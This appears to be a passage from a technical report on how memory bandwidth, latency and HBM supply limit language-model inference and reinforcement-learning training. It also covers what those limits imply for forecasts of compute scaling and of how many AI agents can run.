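The most common way to shrink the cache is grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one KV head. Erdil calculates that without it, attention over long texts would use less than 1% of the chip's peak compute. The open models he examined have 4 to 12 query heads per KV head, and he estimates that removing the bottleneck would take around 100.

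DeepSeek instead stores one compressed vector per token and layer. DeepSeek-V3 needs about 60 KB per token, a sixth of what Mistral Large 2 needs, although it has more than five times as many parameters. This compression requires about four times as much arithmetic in attention, so decode can become compute-bound at contexts as short as 10,000 tokens. In the H200 tests, Ma and colleagues compared two versions of the same model. The one with compressed caches used 12–25% more energy per token on short outputs and less on longer ones.

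Storing the weights in shorter numbers also reduces the bytes to read, at some risk to the model's accuracy. Erdil's estimates for Llama 3 70B are:

| Weights | Tokens per second | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 83 | $0.70 |
| 8-bit | 99 | $0.37 |
| 4-bit | 122 | $0.23 |

Reducing precision from 16 bits to 4 cuts the cost by two-thirds but makes generation only 47% faster, because communication between GPUs takes as long as before.

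### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding makes decode more like prefill. A small, fast model guesses several tokens ahead, and the large model checks all the guesses in one pass:

1. The small model generates k tokens and records the probability q it gave each one.
2. The large model processes all k tokens at once, which gives the probability p that it would have assigned to each.
3. The software accepts each guess with probability p ÷ q, or always if p is larger, and stops at the first rejection.
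4. It replaces the rejected token with one drawn from the tokens that the small model had made too unlikely.

The text follows exactly the same probabilities as if the large model had written it alone, so the method does not reduce quality. If each guess has a chance a of acceptance:

average tokens per pass = (1 − a^k) ÷ (1 − a)

Erdil found typical acceptance rates of 70–90% for Llama models. At 80%, five guesses yield 3.4 tokens per pass. In the H100 example, an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 12 milliseconds to make five guesses and the large model takes 21 to check them. That comes to about 10 milliseconds per token instead of 21. In Erdil's full model, speed rises by 66% for Llama 3 70B and doubles for the 405-billion-parameter version, at the same cost per token.

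The method uses idle arithmetic capacity, so it works best when there is plenty of it. Checking five guesses takes five times the arithmetic of generating one token, so arithmetic becomes the limit at a batch of about 60 requests instead of 300. An operator whose batches already keep the chips busy would gain little, except on long texts, because one read of the cache then serves several tokens.

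### Separate machines for prefill and decode

When the same GPUs handle both prefill and decode, one user's prompt can delay text generation for everyone else. In the H100 example, a 10,000-token prompt takes at least 0.7 seconds to process, as long as 33 decode steps. Operators can process prompts in smaller pieces between decode steps, or run prefill on separate machines and send the caches over the network. Llama 3 70B's cache for 10,000 tokens is 3.3 GB, which takes 66 milliseconds to send at 50 GB/s. Davies and colleagues report that DeepSeek uses ten times as many nodes for decode as for prefill.

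Each group of machines can then use its own kind of chip. The SPAD design has a prefill chip with larger matrix units and cheaper graphics memory, and a decode chip with full bandwidth but less compute. In simulations, Zhang and colleagues found that the prefill chip was 8% faster than an H100 at 52% lower hardware cost, while the decode chip kept 97% of an H100's decode speed with a 28% lower power rating. Whole clusters cost 19–41% less for the same performance. Buyers could choose the wrong mix of chips, but the simulations still showed savings of 11–43% after the model or workload changed. Memory prices are a bigger concern, and have already hurt NVIDIA's similar plan for Rubin CPX.

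### Weights in on-chip memory

Some chips avoid HBM by keeping the weights in SRAM, the fast memory on the chip itself. A Groq chip has up to 80 TB/s of bandwidth, about 24 times as much as an H100. In 2024, Groq served models two to three times as fast as the quickest provider using NVIDIA chips, about what the cube-root rule predicts.

SRAM's disadvantage is its low capacity. Each Groq chip holds about 230 MB, so storing the 70 GB of weights would take over 300 chips, before counting the KV cache. Ma and Patterson report that Groq and Cerebras, which builds a chip from a whole silicon wafer, both later had to add external DRAM. Davies and colleagues find that designs with DRAM generate more tokens per dollar and per watt, provided latency between chips is low. SRAM is therefore best suited to customers who will pay extra for speed.

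### Ma and Patterson's four proposals

Ma and Patterson argue that chip designers should stop concentrating on FLOP/s for decode and work on memory and latency instead. They propose four directions:

1. High-bandwidth flash stacks flash memory, the kind used in solid-state drives, in the same way as HBM. It would give about ten times the capacity at similar read bandwidth.
2. Processing near memory puts small processors on separate chips close to the memory, for two to five times the usual bandwidth per watt. Processors inside the memory chips would get even more, but software would have to cut the model into pieces of 32–64 MB that rarely interact. Near-memory pieces can be about 1,000 times larger.
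3. 3D stacking places memory and logic on top of each other, so that data can cross the whole surface and not just the edge. Putting processors in the base die of an HBM stack keeps the bandwidth the same but reduces power two- to threefold. A custom design could also raise bandwidth. Stacks are hard to cool, but decode needs so little arithmetic that the logic can run slowly.
4. Low-latency interconnects use fewer hops between chips and let switches combine results on the way. Ma and Patterson even suggest carrying on with an old result when a message arrives late, if the text remains good enough.

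Near-memory processing and 3D stacking address the bandwidth limit most directly, and faster interconnects reduce the latency that Erdil identifies as the next limit. Flash adds capacity, which helps decoding only indirectly, by letting a model fit on fewer GPUs or making room for a larger batch.

### High-bandwidth flash

Flash is attractive while HBM is scarce, and researchers have already simulated using flash in several roles. The table gives Ma and Patterson's approximate figures for one stack of flash and one of HBM.

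| | HBM4 | High-bandwidth flash |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 48 GB | 512 GB |
| Read bandwidth | 1,638 GB/s | 1,638 GB/s |
| Power | 40 W | Up to 80 W |
| Read delay | 10–100 ns | Thousands of ns |
| Smallest read | 32 bytes | 4,096 bytes |
| Write endurance | High | Low |

The read delay is probably the easiest problem to solve, because the GPU needs the weights in a predictable order and can request them early. At 1.6 TB/s with a delay of 1 microsecond, about 1.6 MB is in transit at any moment, so a small buffer can hide the delay. *Exploring High-Bandwidth Flash for Modern LLM Inference* (Son, Park and colleagues, 2026) assumes a buffer of about 3 MB per stack.

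Son and colleagues simulated GPUs with flash in place of seven or all eight HBM stacks. With eight GPUs, the flash systems could run batches 1.3 to 5.3 times as large as with HBM while generating each token within a tenth of a second. A single GPU with flash could run models that need at least four GPUs with HBM. But these gains depend on flash reaching its promised bandwidth. At the 0.35 TB/s per stack that they project from existing fast flash, batches were often smaller than with HBM, and up to 95% of the capacity went unused.

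Even the promised bandwidth of flash is low for its capacity. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* describes the chip company OXMIQ's model of a 72-GPU rack, which has 20.7 TB of memory and 1,584 TB/s of bandwidth with HBM, or 294.9 TB and 922 TB/s with flash. Reading the entire memory would take 13 milliseconds with HBM and 320 milliseconds with flash. If generating each token required reading all the data in flash, a user would get about three tokens per second. The extra capacity is therefore most useful for data that a language model reads only occasionally, such as rarely used experts.

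Wear is a more serious problem. A flash cell that stores one bit lasts for about 100,000 write cycles. A GPU with 4 TB of such flash could write about 4.3 GB per second on average for three years, if it spread the writes evenly across all cells. That is enough to store the KV cache for about 13,000 tokens per second with Llama 3 70B, counting both prompts and answers. Son and colleagues found that storing KV caches in flash would need far more than 100,000 cycles in most of the cases they studied.

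Scheduling can greatly reduce wear on the flash. In *Characterizing High Bandwidth Flash for LLM Serving*, Yu, Wong and colleagues (2026) kept all eight HBM stacks, added eight flash stacks behind them, and moved only older caches to the flash. Admitting fewer requests at once and favouring those whose caches were already on the device extended the flash's estimated life from 0.99 to 13.63 years. With denser cells that last 10,000 cycles, the flash would wear out in 1.36 years under the same workload.

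The fastest flash designs in these simulations finished their workloads in 21–87% less time than HBM alone. But for the large mixture-of-experts model, each user waited about 65% longer per token on average. The comparison favours flash because the best design has twice as many memory stacks as the HBM-only system. When flash replaced half the HBM instead, a dense model ran 6% slower than with HBM alone.

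Li and colleagues found a much larger loss when they used flash to directly replace the solid-state drives that hold idle KV caches. In simulations based on records of real traffic, average response times became 2 to 5.5 times as long. The flash took the place of half the fast memory beside each GPU, so fewer requests could run at once. Changing the flash's read and write delays by a factor of 3.75 altered response times by less than 1%. Writes also outnumbered reads in every record, which wore out the flash and heated it to its temperature limit well below its peak bandwidth.

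These failures involve data that changes with every request, and Ma and Patterson had already ruled out flash for such data. They recommend flash for weights, which do not change while a model is in service, and for large collections of documents or code that change slowly. Storing the weights of a very large mixture-of-experts model in flash could reduce the number of GPUs needed to hold the model, but fast decode would still need HBM for the KV caches.

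## Reinforcement learning: training that spends its time generating text

Slow decode affects training as well as inference, because developers now train models on their own output. In pre-training, the text already exists, so the GPUs can process millions of tokens at once. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model first has to generate its attempts at a task, one token at a time.

### One round of the loop

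Many developers use a version of a method called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). In its simplest form, one round goes as follows:

1. The generating GPUs attempt each task several times. The task might be a maths problem or a bug to fix. An AI agent also runs commands during its attempt, in an isolated computing environment called a sandbox.
2. A grader scores each attempt, using tests, a known answer or another model.
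3. The training GPUs compare each score with the average for the same task. If two of eight attempts pass (1 point each) and six fail (0 points), the average is 0.25, so each pass counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25.
4. They run the forward and backward passes on the attempts, and shift the weights to make the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely.
5. They send the new weights to the generating GPUs.

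Each stage has its own usual limit:

| Stage | Usual limit |
|---|---|
| Generating tokens | Memory bandwidth |
| Reading tasks and tool results (prefill) | Arithmetic |
| Running tools and tests | CPU capacity and waiting time |
| Updating the weights | Arithmetic, if the batch is large enough |
| Sending out the new weights | Network bandwidth |

The last stage, loading the new weights onto the machines that generate text, is usually short. Beam's weights take up about 1 TB at 16 bits per weight. If eight GPUs share a copy of the model and each has a 50 GB/s network card, they can load new weights in 2.5 seconds. Reflection copies the weights straight from the training GPUs' memory, and the generating machines pass them on to one another.

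Prefill can be a large load even when most of the input is cached. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, more than 94% of the input to the generating GPUs was already in the KV cache. For much of the run, the GPUs still processed more uncached input tokens than they generated, because agents' conversations keep growing and each weight update makes the old cache out of date.

### Generation's share of the time

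Generation takes most of the time in RL training. *RollPacker* (2025) measured three kinds of task with answers of up to 16,000 tokens. Generation took about 70% of each step, updating the weights 21–23%, and scoring 5–13%. At the same maximum length, *History Rhymes* (2025) reports 91% for a maths model and 84% for a coding model. More recent figures are somewhat lower, at 60–80% in *BatchGen* (2026) and 50–76% in *TAILROLL* (2026). *SortedRL* (2026) identifies HBM bandwidth as the main constraint and reports that one round of generation typically takes 15–20 minutes for a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters.

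Generation takes most of the time but only about a quarter of the arithmetic, because generating a token takes a third as much arithmetic as training on it. Based on the time shares reported in *RollPacker*, the GPUs do arithmetic about a tenth as fast when generating text as when updating the weights.

Reflection used about 10,500 GB300s for RL and split them between generation and training. There were 3.9 to 5.4 generating GPUs for each training GPU, so more than three-quarters of them generated text. The run made over 100 million attempts in about four weeks, and the median attempt took 12 minutes. If that were also the average, about 30,000 attempts would have been in progress at any moment, or three to four per generating GPU. Even if 64 GPUs shared one copy of the weights, each copy would have handled only about 220 attempts at once. A model as sparse as Beam needs more than 6,000 at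 once to keep the GPUs' arithmetic units busy. The true average was probably longer than 12 minutes, but it would have to be about 30 times as long to reach 6,000 attempts per copy.

### Waiting for the longest attempts

In synchronous training, the weights cannot change until every attempt in the batch is finished, and a few attempts take far longer than the rest. In *RollPacker*'s tests, three-quarters of the attempts ended within roughly 750 to 1,100 tokens, depending on the task, but the longest ran to 16,000. *APRIL* (2025) found that, with a limit of 32,768 tokens, more than half the attempts ended within a few thousand tokens and a few ran almost to the limit.

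GPUs that generate short answers finish early and then wait for the others. In *RollPacker*, GPU utilisation peaks near 80% at the start of a round, then falls quickly to zero on each GPU that runs out of work. In *History Rhymes*, the first GPU to finish was idle for about 76% of the generation phase. *BatchGen* reports that the last eight or fewer attempts, each over 40,000 tokens long, took up 30–80% of generation time.

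Buying more GPUs does not solve this. *TAILROLL* gives a lower bound, in which an engine is a group of GPUs running one copy of the model:

generation time ≥ the larger of (total work ÷ number of engines) and (time for the longest attempt)

Suppose a batch needs 5,000 engine-minutes of work and its longest attempt takes 33 minutes. With 50 engines, generation takes at least 100 minutes. With 150 engines, it takes at least 33 minutes, and with 1,000 it still takes at least 33.

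The bound assumes that each attempt takes a fixed time, so a developer can get below it by speeding up the slowest attempts. *BatchGen* uses the idle GPUs for this and switches the last attempts to 8-bit numbers, but that shortened generation by only 5–10%.

### Learning from slightly outdated attempts

Asynchronous training avoids most of the waiting. The generating GPUs keep starting new attempts, and the training GPUs update the weights whenever enough attempts have finished. *GAC* (2026) traces the idea to A3C and IMPALA, earlier RL systems that let many workers gather experience without waiting for one another.

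Beam would have been hard to train if each update had to wait for every attempt to finish. About 2% of its attempts took more than an hour, and in about one update in five, at least one attempt had taken more than six hours. Reflection sent new weights to the generating GPUs after every update, and attempts in progress continued with them, so one attempt could contain text from several versions of the model. Reflection discarded attempts that passed a task-dependent deadline.

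Asynchronous training suffers from staleness, meaning that the model learns from attempts that older versions of itself produced. The standard correction multiplies each attempt's influence by an importance ratio, the probability of the text under the current weights divided by its probability under the old ones. This ratio can become extreme over a long text. If each of 10,000 tokens is just 0.1% more likely under the new weights, the ratio for the whole attempt is about 22,000, and that one attempt would far outweigh the rest of the batch. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) identifies such large ratios as a source of noisy gradients.

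Developers can limit the damage in several ways. *Stale but Stable* (2026) sets a tighter limit on changes for the tokens that seem most out of date. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) filters finished attempts, and treats staleness from generation separately from staleness that builds up while an attempt waits for the training GPUs. In the paper's test, this method reached its best score sooner than synchronous or ordinary asynchronous training did.

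Beam is the best evidence that a large run can tolerate moderate staleness. On average, its training tokens came from weights that were five updates old. The gap between the probabilities used in generation and in training was about two and a half times as large as just after a restart, when all the text came from the current weights. Training still remained stable, and scores on tasks outside the training data kept rising. Reflection traced the largest part of the staleness to differences in how long attempts at the same task took. GRPO compares those attempts with one another, so the quick ones often wait for the slow ones.

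### Serial time in a three-month run

Asynchronous training keeps the GPUs busy, but it does not make a long attempt finish sooner. At 50 tokens per second, an attempt of 100,000 tokens takes about 33 minutes, however many GPUs the developer has. If the agent also uses tools and spends half an hour waiting for programs to run, the attempt takes over an hour.

If each update has to wait for one such attempt, a three-month run has time for about 3,900 updates. A pre-training run with one-second steps could make 7.9 million in the same period. The table leaves out tool use and the time for the updates themselves.

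| Tokens in the longest attempt | Time at 50 tokens per second | Updates in three months | Updates at 100 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.3 minutes | 39,000 | 79,000 |
| 100,000 | 33 minutes | 3,900 | 7,900 |
| 1 million | 5.6 hours | 390 | 790 |

These speeds are realistic for a large model. Reflection used 50 and 100 tokens per second per user as reference points when it tested Beam on eight B300s.

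An asynchronous run can make many more updates than the table allows, because it keeps updating on shorter attempts while long ones continue. But the model still can't learn from a 33-minute attempt until it ends. The extra updates may also have to be smaller. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) found that the largest stable learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, is roughly inversely proportional to staleness. Ten updates at a tenth of the learning rate move the weights about as far as one full-sized update, so fitting more updates into the same 33 minutes might gain little. This result is for GRPO without any correction for staleness, and better methods may allow higher learning rates.

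Serial time is a looser limit than the table suggests, for three reasons. The developer can score thousands of attempts per update, which makes each update more reliable up to the critical batch size. It can also pay for faster generation by running fewer attempts at once on each group of GPUs. The longest tasks also may not need to be in the training data. Tillman (2026) argues in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* that some models now keep improving when they use far more compute on a task than they did in training. If so, a developer could train on attempts of 100,000 tokens and still get a model that makes good use of a million. How well this works for tasks that take days is much less certain.

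### Reinforcement learning's share of compute

RL has gone from a small addition to a major part of training in under two years. In May 2025, Epoch AI wrote that if RL compute kept growing tenfold every few months, it could catch up with the largest training runs within about a year. In June 2025, SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, wrote that AI companies were still spending little on RL compared with pre-training.

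Lambert's lecture *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (2026) compares GPU-hours for three models. The pre-training figure for Beam below is lower than Lambert's upper limit of 4.1 million GPU-hours because it is calculated from the 21.9 days that Reflection reports.

| Model | Pre-training GPU-hours | RL GPU-hours | RL ÷ pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 2.66 million | 0.14 million | 0.05 |
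| Beam (October 2026) | 3.2 million | 7.1 million | 2.2 |
| Inkling 2 Small (November 2026) | About 0.11 million | About 0.44 million | About 4 |

The figure for Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small is the least certain because Lambert had to estimate how many GPUs its pre-training used.

The largest companies disclose less. Lambert cites a SemiAnalysis estimate of how Anthropic and OpenAI together divide their compute. From early 2024 to the end of 2026, pre-training's share falls from 67% to 7%, while the share for RL and other post-training rises from 5% to 55%. The later quarters are projections, the 55% includes post-training other than RL, and the estimate covers all of the companies' compute rather than one model's training. Still, the shift is so large that RL very probably now takes more of their GPU time than pre-training does.

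RL's share of FLOP is harder to establish. When Epoch AI estimates the cost of training runs, it assumes an MFU of 15–35% for pre-training but only 5–20% for RL. At 5–20%, Beam's RL would have taken 3 × 10^24 to 11 × 10^24 FLOP, compared with 3.3 × 10^24 for pre-training. Counting tokens gives a much lower figure. If the average attempt produced 36,000 tokens (12 minutes at 50 tokens per second), generating and training on 100 million attempts would take only about 0.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Prompts, tool results and the longest attempts would increase this, perhaps severalfold. So although Beam's RL took more than twice the GPU-hours of its pre-training, it may have taken fewer FLOP.

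Two training runs with equal FLOP can therefore take very different amounts of time. At 5% MFU, an RL run with as many FLOP as Beam's pre-training would take about 56 days on the same 6,144 GPUs, compared with 21.9 days for the pre-training.

Pre-training and RL can also need different hardware. Pre-training depends on fast arithmetic and fast links between racks, while RL needs memory bandwidth for generation and many CPUs for the sandboxes. Marshall (2026), in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*, reports that Reflection ran about 1.3 billion sandboxes, counting evaluations and experiments. The sandboxes used up to 883,006 virtual CPUs at once, or about 84 for each GPU in the RL run, and a FLOP count for the model doesn't include their work.

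### Older chips and distant sites

RL is also easier to spread out than pre-training. Different attempts do not depend on one another, so the machines that generate them do not need to exchange data at every step. A developer could generate attempts on chips too old for pre-training, or at sites too far away to take part in it.

Older chips are at less of a disadvantage in generation than in training, because 8-bit arithmetic has sped up more than memory bandwidth since the H100. But they have less memory, and Beam's weights would fill most of seven H100s even at 8 bits. They would also be slower. An attempt that takes 33 minutes on GB300s could take about 80 minutes on H100s, if memory bandwidth were the only limit and the number of GPUs per copy stayed the same. A developer would therefore do better to send short tasks to the older chips and keep the newest ones for long tasks.

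Mixing chips could also create mismatches between generation and training, because different chips and software round numbers slightly differently. In a mixture-of-experts model, a tiny difference can send a token to another expert. Reflection dealt with such mismatches by recording which experts each token used during generation and reusing those choices in training. A developer with several types of chip would probably need similar precautions.

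Distance between sites is a smaller obstacle to generating text than to synchronising gradients. The text of a 100,000-token attempt is about 0.4 MB, although the record of probabilities and expert choices adds to that. Each distant site needs only one copy of the new weights, which its machines can then share. Sending Beam's 1 TB of weights would take about 13 minutes over a 10 Gbit/s connection or 10 seconds over an 800 Gbit/s optical channel. The site can keep generating with the old weights until the new ones arrive, so a slow link makes the attempts staler but leaves no GPU idle. A 13-minute delay would be about as long as Beam's median attempt, and a developer that updates its weights more often than every 13 minutes would need a faster link or would have to skip some versions.

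## What the limits imply for forecasts of scaling

Beam's reinforcement learning took more than twice the GPU-hours of its pre-training but perhaps fewer FLOP. A forecaster who counted only FLOP would therefore have misjudged how much the reinforcement learning cost and how long it took. Most forecasts of AI progress nevertheless use chips to estimate FLOP, and then FLOP to estimate how capable models will become.

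### From chips to capabilities

Getting from chips to FLOP is a multiplication:

training FLOP = chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × MFU × seconds

A shortage of HBM reduces the number of chips. Slow memory and slow networks lower MFU, and steps that must happen in order make a run longer. Lower MFU and longer runs raise the cost, because developers pay for GPUs by the hour.

Training a model with 2 × 10^29 FLOP in nine months would take about 5.3 million Rubin GPUs running at 40% of their 16-bit peak, and would cost about $124 billion at $3.57 per GPU-hour. At 20% of peak, it would take twice as many GPUs or twice as long, and would cost about $248 billion.

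If training compute grows 3.5-fold a year, a one-time halving of model FLOP utilization (MFU) sets the trend back by about seven months. Slower growth causes a longer delay. A 200-fold increase takes 4.2 years at 3.5-fold a year, but 5.8 years at 2.5-fold.

HBM supply can slow growth year after year, and so can network limits once a training run is large enough that GPUs have to wait for data. If utilisation then falls with the cube root or fourth root of the number of GPUs, as Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect, a developer who buys 3.5 times as many GPUs each year gets only 2.3 to 2.6 times as much work from them.

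Training FLOP is an imperfect guide to capability. GPT-6 Astra has the largest training run with a public estimate, but Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch AI's index of general capability, compared with Astra's 169. Epoch AI also finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for other models. Reasoning models write long chains of thought before they answer, and developers train them with reinforcement learning. Both depend heavily on decode, so memory bandwidth now matters more to capabilities than one would expect from pre-training FLOP alone.

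### Epoch AI's forecast for 2030

In 2024, Epoch AI forecast that training runs of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would be feasible by 2030. It estimated the largest run that each of four constraints would allow, assuming that a run lasts two to nine months and that one developer can get 10–40% of the supply of chips or power. An H100 equivalent is a quantity of chips with the same total arithmetic speed as one H100.

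| Constraint | Forecast for 2030 | Largest run, in FLOP | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power, one campus | 1–5 GW | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 | Over 1 GW |
| Power, several sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 | Over 10 GW for all AI chips |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100 equivalents for one run | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 | Over 15 million in total |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 | 23.8 trillion tokens in Beam |
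| Latency | – | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 | Largest run about 10^27 |

Epoch AI expected power to run short first, then chips. Its power estimate starts from Llama 3 405B, which used 27 MW. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP is 5,000 times as large. Epoch AI assumed that chips would become four times as energy-efficient, that 8-bit arithmetic would double efficiency again, and that runs would last three times as long. Together these assumptions reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 6 GW.

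Two of those three factors look doubtful. DeepSeek-V3's training run used 8-bit arithmetic but got about the same FLOP/s from each GPU as Llama 3's 16-bit run, not the expected doubling. DeepSeek's slower links and sparser model may explain this, but large developers now mostly train sparse models too. Without the gain from 8-bit arithmetic, the run would need about 11 GW. If it also lasted only 72 days, as Llama 3's did, it would need about 34 GW, near the top of Epoch AI's range for several sites.

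The supply of power has kept up with the forecast so far. Epoch AI expected AI data centres in North America to grow from 3 GW at the end of 2023 to about 30 GW in 2030, which is about 47% a year. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported Epoch AI's estimate that the world's AI chips needed over 10 GW in January 2026. About 72% of AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022, which suggests roughly 7 GW there, slightly above the forecast path. Single sites have also reached the forecast range. Epoch AI put Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site, then the largest known, at about 1.1 GW, and Colossus 2 has since overtaken it.

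Chip supply is a looser limit. In Epoch AI's central estimate, 100 million H100 equivalents could train a model with 9 × 10^29 FLOP, so a model with 2 × 10^29 FLOP would need about 22 million. If that is a fifth of the world's stock, the total must grow 1.5-fold a year, from 15 million in January 2026 to 110 million by the end of 2030. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. That average includes a surge in 2023, when quarterly additions were growing about sixfold a year. Since 2024 they have grown about 2.5-fold a year, according to Bogaart and colleagues. The HBM shortage would have to slow growth much further to make the forecast unachievable.

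The data estimate is harder to check because developers now create much of their training material through reinforcement learning. No disclosed run has come near the limit. Beam's 23.8 trillion tokens are about a seventeenth of the lowest estimate for 2030.

The newer measurements of the critical batch size suggest a higher latency limit than the one in Epoch AI's forecast. But the forecast predates reasoning models, so it leaves out the time a reinforcement learning run spends waiting for long attempts to finish.

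Epoch AI did not include network bandwidth inside a cluster among its four constraints, but it did calculate that links of 4 to 20 petabits per second between sites would support runs of 3 × 10^29 to 2 × 10^31 FLOP. A few months later, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimated that the limit inside a cluster was a tenth of the run size forecast for 2030. The 72-GPU racks now in use probably raise that limit to between 10^29 and 10^30 FLOP, so a run of the forecast size might lose some efficiency but would still be possible.

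The main reason for doubt is how slowly the largest runs have grown recently. To reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2030, they would have to grow about 3.5-fold a year from GPT-6 Astra's 10^27 FLOP in September 2026. Growth has averaged fivefold a year since 2020, but the record only doubled in the 14 months after Grok 4 reached 5 × 10^26 FLOP in July 2025. At that pace, the largest run in 2030 would be about 10^28 FLOP. However, one gap between two records is weak evidence of a trend, and developers may have put their new chips to other uses, such as reinforcement learning and serving customers.

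### AI 2027 and specialised inference chips

*AI 2027* is a scenario from April 2025 in which AI companies automate their own research within about two years. Its hardware supplement, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), projected that the world would have 100 million H100 equivalents by December 2027. Dean expected chip performance to improve 1.35-fold a year and chip production to grow 1.65-fold a year. Dean expected HBM and advanced packaging to limit production, because logic wafers would stay plentiful through December 2027.

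This part of the forecast has held up well. Dean expected 18 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate of over 15 million. If the total keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, as 8-bit capacity recently did, it will reach 39 million at the end of 2026 and 101 million a year later, close to Dean's figures of 40 million and 100 million.

The forecast for AI copies is much more speculative. Dean expected a leading company to run about a million copies of a superintelligent model by the end of 2027, each thinking at 50 times human speed, or 500 words per second. Running them would use 6% of the company's compute, mostly on specialised inference chips. Dean based this estimate on memory bandwidth, but counted compute in H100 equivalents elsewhere.

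The choice of unit makes a large difference. The company would have 15 to 20 million H100 equivalents, so 6% of them is about a million, or one for each copy. At three-quarters of a word per token, 500 words per second is about 670 tokens per second. For a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, generating them at that rate would take only about 7% of an H100's peak 8-bit throughput.

Memory bandwidth is a much tighter limit. An H100 can read about 5 GB in the time available for each token. With a compressed KV cache like DeepSeek-V3's, reading the cache for about 70,000 tokens of context would use all of that time, leaving none for the weights. The forecast therefore requires chips with much more bandwidth per unit of arithmetic, or models with smaller caches.

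Dean's total in H100 equivalents would be almost the same without these chips, which are the main reason the forecast has the average chip reach 2.4 times the H100's efficiency in 2027 instead of 2.2 times. But without them, the copies would be slower or fewer.

GPUs are still far from the speed in the forecast. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) gives the November 2026 Vera Rubin results from MLCommons, an industry group that runs standard speed tests. With five requests at once, each user got 161 tokens per second, or about 12 times human speed by Dean's measure. With 1,536 requests at once, the system produced 61 times as much text in total, but each user got only 32 tokens per second. Chips that keep a model's weights in on-chip memory are faster, but a large model needs very many of them.

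### Counting agents from HBM

Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate how many agents future hardware could run. An agent here is one session of a model that works continuously. They start from the supply of HBM:

1. They project how much HBM suppliers will ship from 2025 through 2027.
2. They divide this by the HBM in a GB300 to get a number of equivalent GPUs.
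3. They multiply by the number of agents one such GPU can run at once.

The hardware could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents using today's most capable models. Running day and night, they would work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees, which implies about 33 to 167 million agents if each employee works 40 hours a week. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model, the same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents, which Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, calls the upper bound.

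The hardware is the same in both cases, so the choice of model alone changes the estimated number of agents by a factor of 11 to 57. A forecaster who knew the HBM supply exactly could still be wrong about that number by more than tenfold.

The totals also assume that all the chips run agents. To check revenue, Li and Bye assume that only 20% of compute serves paying customers. Top-tier agents would then work as many hours as 28 to 140 million people, comparable to the 100 million knowledge workers in the United States. At current prices, the agents would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. If the revenue of leading developers keeps growing fivefold a year, it will reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027, so prices would have to fall or much of the capacity would go unsold.

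A glut is far from certain. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Sevilla (2026) found that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. Delays in building data centres could also keep many of the chips out of service past 2027.

### Why inference capacity grew faster than compute

FLOP/s is a poor guide to how many agents a chip can run. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, introduced the Inference Performance Index, which also accounts for memory and communication between chips. It models how each system handles the same agent workload and gives the result in GB300 equivalents. By this measure, a GB300 has about 25 times the capacity of an H100, though its 8-bit arithmetic is only 2.5 times as fast. Chips of the same generation have about 1.9 times as much capacity per GPU in a 72-GPU rack as in an eight-GPU server.

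No single specification improved 25-fold. Memory bandwidth rose 2.4-fold, and HBM per GPU rose 3.6-fold, from 80 GB to 288 GB. But the weights take up a fixed amount of space, so the number of agents that fit grows faster than total memory. Beam's weights take about 501 GB at 8 bits. Eight H100s have 640 GB, which leaves 139 GB for KV caches. Eight GB300s have 2,304 GB, which leaves 1,803 GB, or 13 times as much. If each agent's cache takes 6 GB, the older server has room for 23 agents and the newer one for 300. SemiAnalysis also stresses that long conversations fill HBM with caches and that agents need fast transfers of those caches between machines.

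Measurements on real hardware show an even wider gap. Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models and hardware, replays recorded coding sessions and counts how many agents a system can run before responses become too slow. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* gives 57.5 agents per GPU for the GB300 and 1.4 for the H200, which has more and faster memory than the H100. Tests with a cut-off exaggerate differences between chips, because a system that just misses the speed target with a few agents scores close to zero. But buyers do have such targets, so the advantage is real for fast, long-running agents, though it would be smaller for short questions.

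Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, combined the index with data on chip sales. Over the year, capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold and 8-bit arithmetic 2.6-fold. The gap arises because new GB300s joined a stock that still contained many older chips. A simplified stock of only two kinds of chip reproduces both figures:

| | Start of year | End of year | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
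| H100s | 100 | 100 | – |
| GB300s | 25 | 129 | – |
| 8-bit arithmetic, in H100s | 162.5 | 422.5 | 2.6-fold |
| Agent capacity, in GB300s | 29 | 133 | 4.6-fold |

At the start, the H100s supply most of the FLOP/s but only 4 of the 29 units of agent capacity. Replacing them with other chips, or adding other chips until they outnumber the H100s, therefore makes agent capacity grow faster than total FLOP/s.

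Forecasters should not extend the 4.6-fold rate for many years. If the example continued for another year with only GB300s, and arithmetic again grew 2.6-fold, agent capacity would grow threefold. Agent capacity can keep growing much faster than arithmetic only if each new generation improves as much for agents as Blackwell did.

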